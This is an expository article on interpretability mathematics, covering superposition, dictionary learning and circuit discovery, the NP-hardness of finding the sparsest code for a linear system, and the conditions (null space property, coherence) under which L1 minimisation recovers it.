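# The hardness of finding the sparsest explanation, and when L1 relaxation is valid in interpretability

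## What is a sparsest explanation, and where does interpretability look for one?

Interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a trained neural network represents, and which parts of the network produce a given output. Explanations in this field are often lists. For example, one internal state of a language model might break down into twenty recognisable features, or fifty of the model's components might suffice for some behaviour. Many lists fit the same data, and researchers usually look for the shortest one, called the sparsest explanation. In general, no known method finds it in reasonable time, so researchers solve an easier problem instead, typically minimising the total size of the parts rather than their number. Mathematicians have worked out when this substitution gives the right answer for systems of linear equations, but the question is less settled for neural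 networks.

### Activations, features and superposition

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of d numbers called its activation, y. The activation would need little decoding if each of these numbers (each neuron) responded to one recognisable property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports some neurons like this in image models, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

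Elhage and colleagues work instead with features, properties of the input that the network represents as directions in its activations. They found the term hard to define. A feature could be any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They have the last definition in mind, though they concede that it is slightly circular. The number of features in a network depends on which definition is used.

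The linear picture goes as follows. Each feature has a direction, a vector of d numbers. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Put the m directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and put the m strengths in a vector x, the code. Then

y = Dx.

The features may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input; only the step from features to activation is linear. Real activations fit the equation approximately at best. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a residual term for whatever the features leave out.

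A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. A network in superposition represents more than d features, so some of their directions must overlap. The overlaps can be small, since a high-dimensional space holds exponentially many almost-orthogonal directions, but they cause interference, meaning that an inner product between the activation and one feature's direction also includes a small contribution from every overlapping feature that is present. Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important ones, in orthogonal directions. At 80% sparsity it represented four features,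 as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a proof for a closely related network, which compresses its input to d numbers and reconstructs it with an odd power as the activation function. Let p be the probability that a given feature is present. With orthogonal directions, training can reduce the reconstruction error by at most order pd. With superposition and a cubic activation, the maximum reduction is of order pd³, provided that p is very small and there are more than d³ features. The gain disappears with a linear activation. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about language models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how much of their toy results would generalise. Polysemantic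 neurons do not prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two orthogonal feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still orthogonal.

### One activation, many codes

Superposition gives D more columns than rows, so y no longer determines x. For example, let D have the unit-length columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2, and let y = (1,1). The code (1,1,0) rebuilds y from the first two columns, and (0,0,√2) rebuilds it from the last column alone. Adding any multiple of n = (1,1,−√2) to a code leaves the activation unchanged, because Dn = 0. Every code for y has the form (1−s, 1−s, √2·s) for some number s. For any matrix D with more columns than rows, some nonzero n satisfies Dn = 0, so an activation with one code has infinitely many.

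Choosing among them requires a measure of size. The L0 count is the number of nonzero entries in a code, and the L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The table also includes Euclidean length for comparison.

| Code | s | L0 count | L1 norm | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 0.5 | 3 | 1.71 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

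The code that uses one column has both the lowest L0 count and the lowest L1 norm. Minimising Euclidean length, the textbook method for a system with too few equations, gives the middle row, where every entry is nonzero. The L1 norm also depends on the lengths of the columns, which the L0 count ignores. If the last column were (0.1, 0.1), the one-column code would need a strength of 10, so its L1 norm would be 10, compared with 2 for the two-column code, while its L0 count would still be 1. This is why dictionaries conventionally have columns of unit length. The two measures can disagree even then, and most of the theory of L1 minimisation is about the conditions under which they agree.

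The sparsest code may also not be the one that produced the activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, placing red, green and blue in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a medium salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0). Picking the sparsest code for that point gives dark red, which is wrong whenever the colour was salmon. If every colour mixes at most two of the primaries, in nonnegative amounts, each point has exactly one code, but this excludes salmon and white. Shi and colleagues use the same geometry to show that when all three features are equally present, the activation is zero, as it is when none is present, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart. The equation y = Dx doesn't favour the sparse answer, so any reason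 to prefer it has to come from knowledge, or a guess, about the inputs.

### Three searches under one name

It is easy to run together three problems that all look for something sparse.

In **sparse coding**, the dictionary D and one activation y are given, and the goal is to find the code x with the lowest L0 count such that Dx = y, or Dx is close to y when there is noise. The example above is a sparse coding problem, and so are the classical problems for which L1 minimisation has guarantees.

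**Dictionary learning** does not assume that the matrix D is known, an assumption that *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) calls "unrealistic". The researcher starts with a large collection of activations, fixes the number of columns m, and searches for a dictionary and a code for every activation, such that the codes are sparse on the whole. Klindt and colleagues describe a procedure that alternates between finding the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. Sparse coding is thus a step inside dictionary learning. The search needs limits on both the number of columns and their length. Without a cap on m, every activation could become its own column, and each code would have a single nonzero entry and explain nothing. Without a fixed column length, stretching the columns and shrinking the codes would drive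 the L1 norm towards zero without making the codes any sparser. Sparse autoencoders, the tool that interpretability researchers most often use here, learn a dictionary together with a quick rule for predicting codes, though how well that rule finds sparse codes is a separate question.

**Circuit discovery** selects components of a trained network and uses no dictionary. It starts with the network, a behaviour, a set of inputs, a rule for replacing removed components (with zero or their average value, for example), and a test of whether the reduced network still behaves like the full one. The selection is written as a mask, a vector with a 1 for each component to keep and a 0 for each to remove. A circuit that passes the test is faithful, and the goal is to find a faithful circuit with as few components as possible. The set of inputs can vary widely. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit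 Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) distinguishes circuits that match the network on a known, finite set of inputs from circuits that match it on every possible input. The effects of removing components also need not add up, since removing either of two components alone can break a circuit that still works when both are removed.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show that a circuit can be "smallest" in different senses. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, whose values it combines by exclusive-or (the result is 1 when an odd number of the values are 1). One component computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", and the last is always 0. Everything cancels except x₂, so the whole network computes x₂, and the component that computes x₂ is a faithful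 circuit on its own. That component together with both copies of x₁ is also a faithful circuit. Removing any one of its three parts breaks it, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it faithful. One copy of x₁ and one copy of "x₁ exclusive-or x₂" also form a faithful circuit. No smaller part of this pair is faithful, yet the pair is twice the size of the circuit that contains only the x₂ component. Hadad and colleagues name each grade of minimality separately, and call a circuit "cardinally minimal" only if no faithful circuit has fewer components. This sense of "smallest" corresponds to the lowest L0 count.

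The same problem arises in sparse coding. The code (1,1,0) uses two columns, and neither can rebuild y = (1,1) alone. A researcher who prunes one part at a time would therefore stop there and miss the sparser code (0,0,√2).

### Why researchers want the small one

One reason to prefer small explanations is practical. Adolfi and colleagues want short descriptions that still allow useful predictions and interventions, and Hadad and colleagues report a common convention in the literature that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. Another reason is that simpler explanations may be more likely to be true. Drawing on the philosophy of science, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts simplicity among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It also links understanding to compression, since a good explanation uses regularities to convey more with less.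 And if each input contains only a few features, the true code is sparse, so searching for sparse codes is a way to search for the true one. Whether small explanations are in fact the true ones is a separate dispute.

Counting parts is only one way to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish it from the length of the explanation in bits and from the length of the shortest program that generates it. They are wary of counting parts because it is often unclear what the parts are, and because an intricate part counts the same as a trivial one. The small example has this problem, since its last column points halfway between the other two. If those two stand for "cat" and "car", the last might be a genuine third feature, or it might be "cat and car" under a single label. In both cases, the explanation that uses the last column has the lower L0 count.

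### What makes a search hard or easy

The obvious method for sparse coding is to try every support, that is, every set of columns that a code might use. With 1,000 columns and ten nonzero entries, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ supports, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about eight million years. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Trying every support takes far longer than that, because m columns have 2^m subsets, and 2^m grows faster than any fixed power of m.

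NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such problem is whether y has a code with at most k nonzero entries. The evidence is the support, which a computer can check by solving the equations using only those columns. P is the class of problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make P and NP equal.

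A proof that a problem is NP-hard usually works by reduction from a problem already known to be NP-hard. The proof gives a polynomial-time method for converting each instance of the known problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the known one quickly too.

The L1 norm is easier to minimise than the L0 count because it is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For the earlier codes (1−s, 1−s, √2·s), the L1 norm is 2|1−s| + √2|s|, which falls steadily from 2 at s = 0 to 1.41 at s = 1 and rises as s moves outside that range. Moving downhill from any starting point therefore leads to s = 1. The L0 count is 3 everywhere except at s = 0, where it drops to 2, and at s = 1, where it drops to 1, so at s = 0.4 there is no slope to follow. The count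 is also not convex, because halfway between the two drops the straight line is at 1.5 while the count is 3. If a set contains the whole segment between any two of its points, every local minimum of a convex function on that set is also a global minimum. The set of all codes for y has this property, and minimising the L1 norm over it is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. The L1 relaxation keeps the equations and replaces the L0 count with the L1 norm.

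None of this contradicts NP-hardness, which is a worst-case claim that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P = NP. Nearly all the instances that come up in practice might still be easy. Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis makes sense for circuits because little is known about which instances interpretability produces, so the sensible first step is to ask what can be solved without extra assumptions. They also take the failures of existing methods as a sign that the hardness shows up in practice, which is a stronger claim, since a method can fail for other reasons.

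Positive results can also cover either every code or only typical ones, and the number of active features they allow can differ a lot. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study codes made of zeros and ones. Their simple decoder takes the inner product of the activation with each dictionary column, adds a constant (a small negative one in the typical case), and sets negative results to zero. This is not L1 minimisation, but the contrast is the same. For dictionaries whose columns all overlap equally and spread evenly over the space, the decoder finds the right support for every code with up to about √d nonzero entries. If each feature is instead present at random, independently of the others, it succeeds with high probability up to about d/log m nonzero entries, for dictionaries that are nearly as well spread and have only small overlaps. With d = 10,000 and m = 100,000, and ignoring constants, these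 figures are 100 and roughly 870 features. The larger figure depends on independence, which is a strong assumption for text, where a mention of a judge makes a mention of a court more likely.

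## Why is finding the sparsest solution of a linear system NP-hard?

Trying every support takes far too long, but a faster method might still exist. A reduction gives reason to doubt it, because a fast algorithm for sparse coding would also solve a problem about sets that is known to be NP-hard. The usual citation for this result is Natarajan (1995), *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*.

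### The reduction

The puzzle is exact cover by 3-sets. An instance consists of 3q elements and a list of m sets, each containing three of the elements. The question is whether some of the sets together contain every element exactly once. Any such selection has q sets, no two of which share an element.

Gilbert, in *Algorithms for sparse analysis*, proves the theorem by turning each set into a column. The matrix D has one row per element and one column per set, with a 1 in the rows of the set's three elements and a 0 elsewhere. The vector y is a column of 3q ones. Constructing D and y takes about 3q × m steps, which is polynomial. The claim is that an exact cover exists if and only if some code x with at most q nonzero entries satisfies Dx = y.

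Suppose first that there is an exact cover. Set the entries of x to 1 for its q sets and to 0 for the rest. Each row then has exactly one 1 among the chosen columns, so Dx = y.

Suppose that some code with at most q nonzero entries satisfies Dx = y. Every entry of y is 1, so at least one of the columns the code uses must be nonzero in each row. Each column is nonzero in only three rows, so q columns cover at most 3q rows, and they cover that many only if no two of them overlap. Since there are 3q rows, the code must use exactly q columns, and their sets form an exact cover. This holds for any real values of the code's nonzero entries, because the argument only counts the rows that the columns cover.

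We could therefore solve the puzzle by finding the sparsest code and checking whether it has q nonzero entries. Dividing the columns by √3 to give them length 1 multiplies the strengths by √3, which doesn't change the number of nonzero entries. If each set had only two elements, the puzzle would be to pair up the elements, a problem that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

### Small instances

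For example, with six elements (q = 2) and the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {1,4,5} and {2,4,6}, element 3 is only in the first set, so x₁ = 1. Element 1 is in the first and third sets, so x₁ + x₃ = 1 and x₃ = 0. Element 2 gives x₄ = 0 in the same way, and element 4 then gives x₂ = 1. The only code is (1,1,0,0), and its nonzero entries select the first two sets, which form the exact cover.

A second instance has the sets {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4,6} and {3,5,6}. Every pair shares exactly one element, so there is no exact cover. The six equations are xᵢ + xⱼ = 1, one for each pair of sets. Comparing x₁ + x₂ = 1 with x₁ + x₃ = 1 gives x₂ = x₃, and similar comparisons make all four strengths equal. The only code is therefore (½,½,½,½), with four nonzero entries. The equations have a solution in both instances, and only the L0 count distinguishes them.

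Both instances are easy because only one code fits each, and ordinary elimination finds it. Hard instances have many more sets and many codes that fit. With 30 elements and 100 sets, for example, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten sets.

If we add {4,5,6} to the second instance, the old code, now written (½,½,½,½,0), still works, but so does (1,0,0,0,1), which is an exact cover. Both have an L1 norm of 2. In every instance of the construction, adding up all 3q equations gives 3(x₁ + … + xₘ) = 3q, so the entries of any code sum to q. Every code without negative entries therefore has an L1 norm of q, and minimising the L1 norm doesn't separate exact covers from the others. The L1 relaxation needs conditions on D and x that exclude such ties.

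One could break the tie with a measure closer to the L0 count, such as the ratio of the L1 norm to the Euclidean length, which is 1.41 for the exact cover here and 2 for the code with four halves. But *On NP-Hardness of L1/L2 Minimization and Bound Theory of Nonzero Entries* (Tao, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) proves that minimising this ratio is itself NP-hard. The set construction shows why for nonnegative codes. The strengths in any row sum to 1, so each strength is at most 1. Their squares therefore sum to at most their total, q, and reach q only when every strength is 0 or 1. The ratio is then at least √q, with equality only for an exact cover, so minimising it would solve the puzzle.

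### Allowing some error

Natarajan's theorem covers approximate solutions, which matters here because activations fit y = Dx only approximately. He fixes a tolerance ε > 0 and asks for the code x with the fewest nonzero entries among those satisfying ‖Dx − y‖ ≤ ε. NGuyen, Soussen and colleagues note in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* that Natarajan extended an existing hardness result for the exact problem to positive tolerances.

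The set construction shows why allowing a small error doesn't make the problem easier. If none of the columns a code uses reaches a given row, the error in that row is 1. Any code with a total error below 1 must therefore reach every row, so the counting argument still applies. For a larger ε, the same argument works if y is multiplied by a number greater than ε.

One can also fix the number of columns at k and minimise the error. Nguyen and colleagues credit the hardness result for this version to Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997). Gilbert adds that even approximating the smallest error to within some factor is NP-hard. When an exact cover exists, the smallest error with q columns is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the approximate solution must also have zero error.

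A third formulation minimises ‖y − Dx‖² plus λ times the L0 count, where λ is the penalty for each column used. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Probabilistic and nonlinear compressive sensing*, point out that this is generally not equivalent to the versions with a fixed limit, so it needs its own proof. NGuyen and colleagues found mistakes in earlier attempts, one of which rescaled the variables by a power 1/p, which is undefined for the L0 count, where p = 0. Their own proof uses exact covers again. An exact cover uses q columns, for a penalty of λq. A code with s fewer columns reduces the penalty by λs but leaves at least 3s rows unreached, each of which adds 1 to the squared error, so the total increases if λ is below 3. They leave λ ≥ 3 open, but rescaling seems to settle it, because multiplying y and x by c multiplies the squared error by c² without changing the count, which has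 the same effect as dividing λ by c².

All of these problems remain hard when strengths must be nonnegative, a natural assumption if a feature is either absent or present to some degree. NGuyen and colleagues observe that the codes representing exact covers contain only zeros and ones, so the same proofs work.

Natarajan also has a positive result, for a greedy method that adds one column at a time. Natarajan bounds the number of columns it uses by

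18 · Opt(ε/2) · ‖D⁺‖² · ln(‖y‖/ε),

rounded up. Here Opt(ε/2) is the smallest number of columns that achieves half the tolerance, and ‖D⁺‖ is the norm of the pseudo-inverse of D, with D's columns scaled to unit length. For orthonormal columns this norm is 1. If ten columns are optimal and the tolerance is a tenth of the length of y, the bound is then 415 columns, which is a weak promise even in the most favourable setting. Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, give an example in which the greedy method does badly because ‖D⁺‖ is large.

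### Settling for too many columns

A researcher might accept 20 columns where 10 would do. NP-hardness of finding the exact minimum doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within a factor of two. Separate theorems do rule out such an algorithm, but most of them rely on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

The simplest proof starts from set cover, which resembles the earlier puzzle but allows the sets to overlap and have any size. Foster and colleagues use a known method for converting a logical formula into a list of m sets and a number k. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, then k disjoint sets cover all the elements. If none does, then no collection of (1−δ)·k·ln m sets covers them, where δ is any constant between 0 and 1. The sets become the columns of D, as before. In the second case, any code that uses at most that many columns misses at least one row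 and has a squared error of at least 1. To make the error larger, they stack many copies of D on top of one another, so that a code that misses a row in one copy misses it in all of them. Therefore, even an algorithm allowed to use roughly ln m times as many columns as necessary and to leave a sizeable error would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

Amaldi and Kann had already proved a much larger factor for exact solutions. They built on a hardness result for a problem in which the equations can't all hold and the goal is to violate as few as possible. This problem is closely related to sparse coding. If the system is Av = b, the violations for an attempted solution v form a vector e = b − Av. Multiplying by a matrix F with FA = 0 removes v and leaves Fe = Fb, so violating the fewest equations means finding the sparsest e. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*,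 use this step to turn error correction into a search for a sparse vector.

The main theorem of Foster and colleagues covers algorithms that may use many more columns than the sparsest solution needs and leave some error. The columns of their matrix represent random subsets of a base set and their complements. The two columns for a subset and its complement add up to the all-ones vector. With high probability, no small collection of columns comes close to that vector unless it includes such a pair. Each column stands for a possible answer to a question about a logical formula, and complementary pairs stand for consistent answers. A sparse solution that nearly fits would therefore supply enough consistent answers to show that the formula is satisfiable.

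The table lists the results for y = Dx, where D has d rows and m columns and some code x with k nonzero entries satisfies the equation exactly. The symbols δ, C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. An algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if its number of steps is at most the input size raised to a power of the input size's logarithm, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time.

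| Result | Columns allowed | Squared error allowed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan | k | ε² | P ≠ NP |
| Foster and colleagues, from set cover | (1−δ)·k·ln m | d^(1−δ) | No algorithm decides satisfiability in about n^(log log n) steps; later work reduces this to P ≠ NP |
| Amaldi and Kann | k·2^((log m)^(1−δ)) | 0 | Deterministic algorithms can't solve all of NP in quasi-polynomial time |
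| Foster and colleagues, main theorem | k·2^((log m)^(1−δ)) | m^(C₁)·d^(1−C₂) | The same, for randomised algorithms |
| Foster and colleagues, conditional theorem | k times a fixed power of m | m^(C₁)·d^(1−C₂) | Randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve all of NP, and a strengthened "projection games conjecture" holds |

The factor 2^((log m)^(1−δ)) grows faster than any power of log m but more slowly than any fixed power of m. For m = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and base-2 logarithms, it is 16 when δ = ½ and 256 when δ = ¼. The results are about growth, so these figures only give a sense of scale. The conjecture in the last row is about proofs that a verifier can check while reading very little of them. Foster and colleagues describe their version as a slight strengthening of a standard conjecture, but it is still the least secure assumption in the table. They also prove versions of their last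 two theorems in which Gaussian noise corrupts y.

None of the theorems in the table settles whether a fast algorithm could find a nearly sparsest code that leaves, say, a fixed 10% of the squared length of y unexplained. This gap matters to a researcher who is content with a rough reconstruction. In Foster and colleagues' instances, y is all ones, so its squared length is d. The allowed squared error of d^(1−δ) is therefore a fraction d^(−δ) of the squared length, and this fraction shrinks as d grows.

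Another limit, noted in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Sparse Linear Regression*, is that the known lower bounds mostly concern algorithms that must output a sparse answer, which is harder than predicting y well by any means. This limit matters less here because a short explanation has to be sparse, whereas a statistician who only wants predictions can use a dense code.

### What the theorem leaves open

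If the number of active features, k, is small and fixed, trying every support in a system with m columns takes about m^k attempts. This is polynomial in m but grows exponentially with k. With 100,000 columns and a billion attempts per second, k = 2 takes five seconds, k = 3 takes about two days and k = 4 takes about 130 years. Candes and Tao knew of nothing essentially better than exhaustive search for the general problem. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2021) argues that, under popular conjectures in complexity theory, no algorithm improves much on brute force.

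Exact solvers try to avoid most of the search. One formulation gives each column a variable z that is either 0 or 1, requires |x| ≤ Bz for some large bound B, and minimises the sum of the z's. The solver branches on whether a given z is 0 or 1. At each branch it lets the remaining z's take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the number of nonzeros. It abandons the branch if that bound is no lower than the count for the best solution found so far. Before any branching, the smallest fractional value each z can take is |x|/B, so the first relaxation minimises the L1 norm divided by B. A tighter relaxation leaves less to search, but in the worst case the solver still visits exponentially many branches.

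This has worked at modest sizes. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, used a related method, branch-and-cut, to find optimal solutions for small instances. Barth and von Petersenn credit Bertsimas and colleagues (2016) with speeding up exact search considerably, but consider the improved method still far too slow for larger datasets. In interpretability, each activation is a new instance, so a solver that needs minutes per activation would be of little use for decoding millions of them. It could still be worth running on a small sample to check how close a faster method comes to the true minimum.

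Some families of instances are easy. If D has d orthonormal columns, the only code for y is x = Dᵀy, and keeping its k largest entries in absolute value gives the best approximation with k columns. Instances are also easy when D has only a few surplus columns. If the codes for y have r free directions, at least one choice of r entries to set to zero leaves a sparsest code as the only solution, so trying every choice will find one. In the five-set instance, r is 1, and setting each entry to zero in turn gives codes with four, two, two, two and four nonzero entries. This search is impractical for a dictionary with tens of thousands of surplus columns.

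Gilbert stresses that the theorem lets an adversary choose both D and y, whereas "natural dictionaries are far from arbitrary". In interpretability, a network's features determine D, and only y changes from input to input. Whether that makes the search easy depends on D. Limiting how much D's columns overlap can help, but *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (2017) suggests that the overlaps may have to be as small as order 1/k before any efficient algorithm can have a general guarantee.

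## When does minimising the L1 norm find the sparsest solution?

The L1 relaxation minimises the L1 norm over all codes x that satisfy Dx = y. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) named it basis pursuit in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*. Theodoridis, Kopsinis and Slavakis (2012), in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing*, trace the idea back to seismology in the 1970s, where the signal reflected from underground layers has only a few large values.

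Chen and colleagues wanted to break signals down into a few waveforms from a large dictionary. One test signal was the sum of six waveforms: a spike, a sinusoid and four short oscillations close together in time and frequency. Basis pursuit, which minimises the L1 norm, identified all six. Minimising Euclidean length spread the signal over every waveform that overlapped with any of them, and a greedy method made mistakes among the four oscillations. Another test signal was the sum of two cosines with nearly equal frequencies. Basis pursuit separated the two cosines, but the greedy method started with a frequency between them and never corrected the error.

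Tests like these don't show when to expect L1 minimisation to succeed. Donoho and Huo (2001), in *Uncertainty principles and ideal atomic decomposition*, studied this question for dictionaries that combine spikes with sinusoids. Any signal can be written using only spikes or only sinusoids, so its code is never unique, but a sufficiently sparse code can still be the only one with so few nonzero entries. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, improved Donoho and Huo's result about when a linear program can replace the L0 search. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, then extended this work from pairs of bases to general dictionaries.

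### The linear program

A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, so it can't contain absolute values. Chen and colleagues remove them by writing the code as x = u − v, where u and v have no negative entries. The problem becomes:

minimise the sum of all entries of u and v, subject to Du − Dv = y, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0.

If uᵢ and vᵢ were both positive, subtracting the smaller from both would leave xᵢ unchanged and reduce the sum. So at the minimum, at least one of them is zero, and uᵢ + vᵢ equals |xᵢ|. The linear program has 2m variables and d equations. Chen and colleagues solved programs with 212,992 variables, using a dictionary of 106,496 waveforms for signals of 8,192 numbers. They could do this because their dictionaries had fast formulas for multiplying by D without storing it. A dictionary learned from a network's activations may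 not have such formulas.

The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, shows how this search differs from pruning. It starts with d linearly independent columns and the strengths that rebuild y from them. At each step it swaps one of them for a column outside the set, choosing the swap that reduces the L1 norm most. With the earlier columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2 and y = (1,1), pruning stops at the code (1,1,0). The simplex method can swap the first column for the third, which lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41 and gives the code (0,0,√2), where the second column is no longer needed.

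### Why the minimum uses few columns

The codes with an L1 norm of at most r form a solid shape with its corners on the axes. The shape is a rhombus when D has two columns and an octahedron when it has three. The codes that satisfy Dx = y form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set. The solution to basis pursuit is where the shape first touches this flat set as r increases from zero. This is usually at a corner or along an edge, where some entries are zero. The corresponding shape for Euclidean length is a ball, which has no corners, so it usually touches the flat set at a point where every entry is nonzero. In the example above, the octahedron first touches the line of codes at the corner (0,0,√2).

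Some L1 minimiser has at most d nonzero entries, where d is the dimension of the space containing the columns of D. Suppose that x minimises the L1 norm but uses linearly dependent columns. Then some nonzero vector n satisfies Dn = 0 and is nonzero only where x is. Adding a small multiple of n to x changes no signs, so the L1 norm changes in proportion to the multiple. The norm can't decrease in either direction, because x is a minimiser, so it must stay constant. We can therefore add or subtract n until one of the nonzero entries reaches zero, which gives another minimiser with fewer nonzero entries. Repeating this step until the columns in use are independent leaves at most d of them, because a d-dimensional space has at most d independent directions.

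The argument only shows that some minimiser uses at most d columns, and d can be far larger than k. For an activation with 10,000 entries, the limit is 10,000 columns. Chen and colleagues note that a generic linear program has a solution with exactly as many nonzero entries as equations. Basis pursuit returns a much sparser code only for special activations, and it needs further conditions to return the sparsest one.

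One could use a measure closer to the L0 count, such as the sum of |xᵢ|^p, which approaches the count as p approaches zero. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) considers this measure, but for p between 0 and 1 the problem is not convex and is very difficult to solve in general. The smallest exponent that keeps the problem convex is p = 1, which gives the L1 norm.

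An L1 penalty also tends to set strengths to zero when Dx need not equal y exactly. Theodoridis and colleagues work out the case of orthonormal columns, where the best strengths without a penalty are the inner products of y with the columns. Minimising ‖y − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖² divides each of these strengths by 1 + λ. Using the L1 norm as the penalty instead moves each strength towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, strengths of 3 and 0.4 become 1.5 and 0.2 under the squared penalty, and 2.5 and 0 under the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty removes the weak column, but it also makes the strong column's strength 0.5 too small.

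### The null space property

Any two codes for the same activation differ by a vector in the null space of D, the set of vectors n with Dn = 0. Whether basis pursuit recovers every sparse code depends only on how the L1 norm of these vectors is spread across their entries.

Write n_S for the vector that agrees with n on a set S of positions and is zero elsewhere, and n_R for the same thing on the remaining positions. The dictionary D has the null space property of order k if

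‖n_S‖₁ < ‖n_R‖₁

for every nonzero n in the null space and every set S of at most k positions. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives an equivalent form: any k entries of n must hold less than half of its L1 norm. In other words, no vector in the null space is concentrated on k positions.

**Theorem.** Basis pursuit uniquely recovers every code with at most k nonzero entries if and only if D has the null space property of order k.

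To prove that the property is sufficient, let x be a code whose nonzero entries all lie in S, where S has at most k positions. Let z be any other code for the same activation, and let n = z − x, so that Dn = 0 and n is not zero. On S, z equals x + n, and by the triangle inequality its L1 norm there is at least ‖x‖₁ − ‖n_S‖₁. Outside S, x is zero, so z equals n. Therefore

‖z‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ − ‖n_S‖₁ + ‖n_R‖₁ > ‖x‖₁.

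Every competing code has a larger L1 norm than x, so x is the only minimiser.

To prove that the property is necessary, suppose that basis pursuit recovers every code with at most k nonzero entries. Let n be any nonzero vector in the null space and S any set of at most k positions. Since n = n_S + n_R and Dn = 0, the codes n_S and −n_R produce the same activation, and they are distinct because n is nonzero. Since n_S has at most k nonzero entries, it is by assumption the unique minimiser, so its L1 norm is smaller than that of −n_R, which is the inequality in the definition.

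Under the null space property of order k, a code with at most k nonzero entries is also the unique sparsest code for its activation. If two different codes with at most k nonzero entries gave the same activation, then by the theorem each would be the unique minimiser of the L1 norm, which is impossible. The theorem's proof handles one support at a time, and *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* (2009) credits the version for a single fixed support to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen.

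In the dictionary with three columns, every vector in the null space is a multiple of n = (1, 1, −√2), whose L1 norm is 3.41. The largest entry in absolute value is 1.41, less than half of this norm, so the property holds for k = 1. The two largest absolute values add up to 2.41, more than half, so it fails for k = 2. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every code that uses one column but not every code that uses two.

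The property also explains the tie in the set-cover example, where the codes (½,½,½,½,0) and (1,0,0,0,1) had the same L1 norm. Their difference is (−½,½,½,½,−1). The absolute values of its first and last entries sum to 1.5, exactly half of the total of 3, but the theorem requires strictly less than half.

### A simpler test from overlaps

The null space property is a condition on infinitely many vectors and every set of k positions. A cruder condition uses the coherence of D, written μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length columns. Computing μ takes one inner product per pair of columns.

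**Theorem.** If a code x for y has k nonzero entries and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then x is the unique sparsest code for y, and basis pursuit recovers it.

This follows from the null space property. Take a vector n with Dn = 0, and take the inner product of Dn with column i. The column has length 1, so it contributes nᵢ, and every other column contributes its own entry of n multiplied by an overlap of at most μ. These contributions add up to zero, which gives

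|nᵢ| ≤ μ(‖n‖₁ − |nᵢ|), and therefore |nᵢ| ≤ ‖n‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ).

So each entry makes up at most μ/(1 + μ) of the L1 norm, and any k entries together make up at most kμ/(1 + μ). This bound is less than half exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

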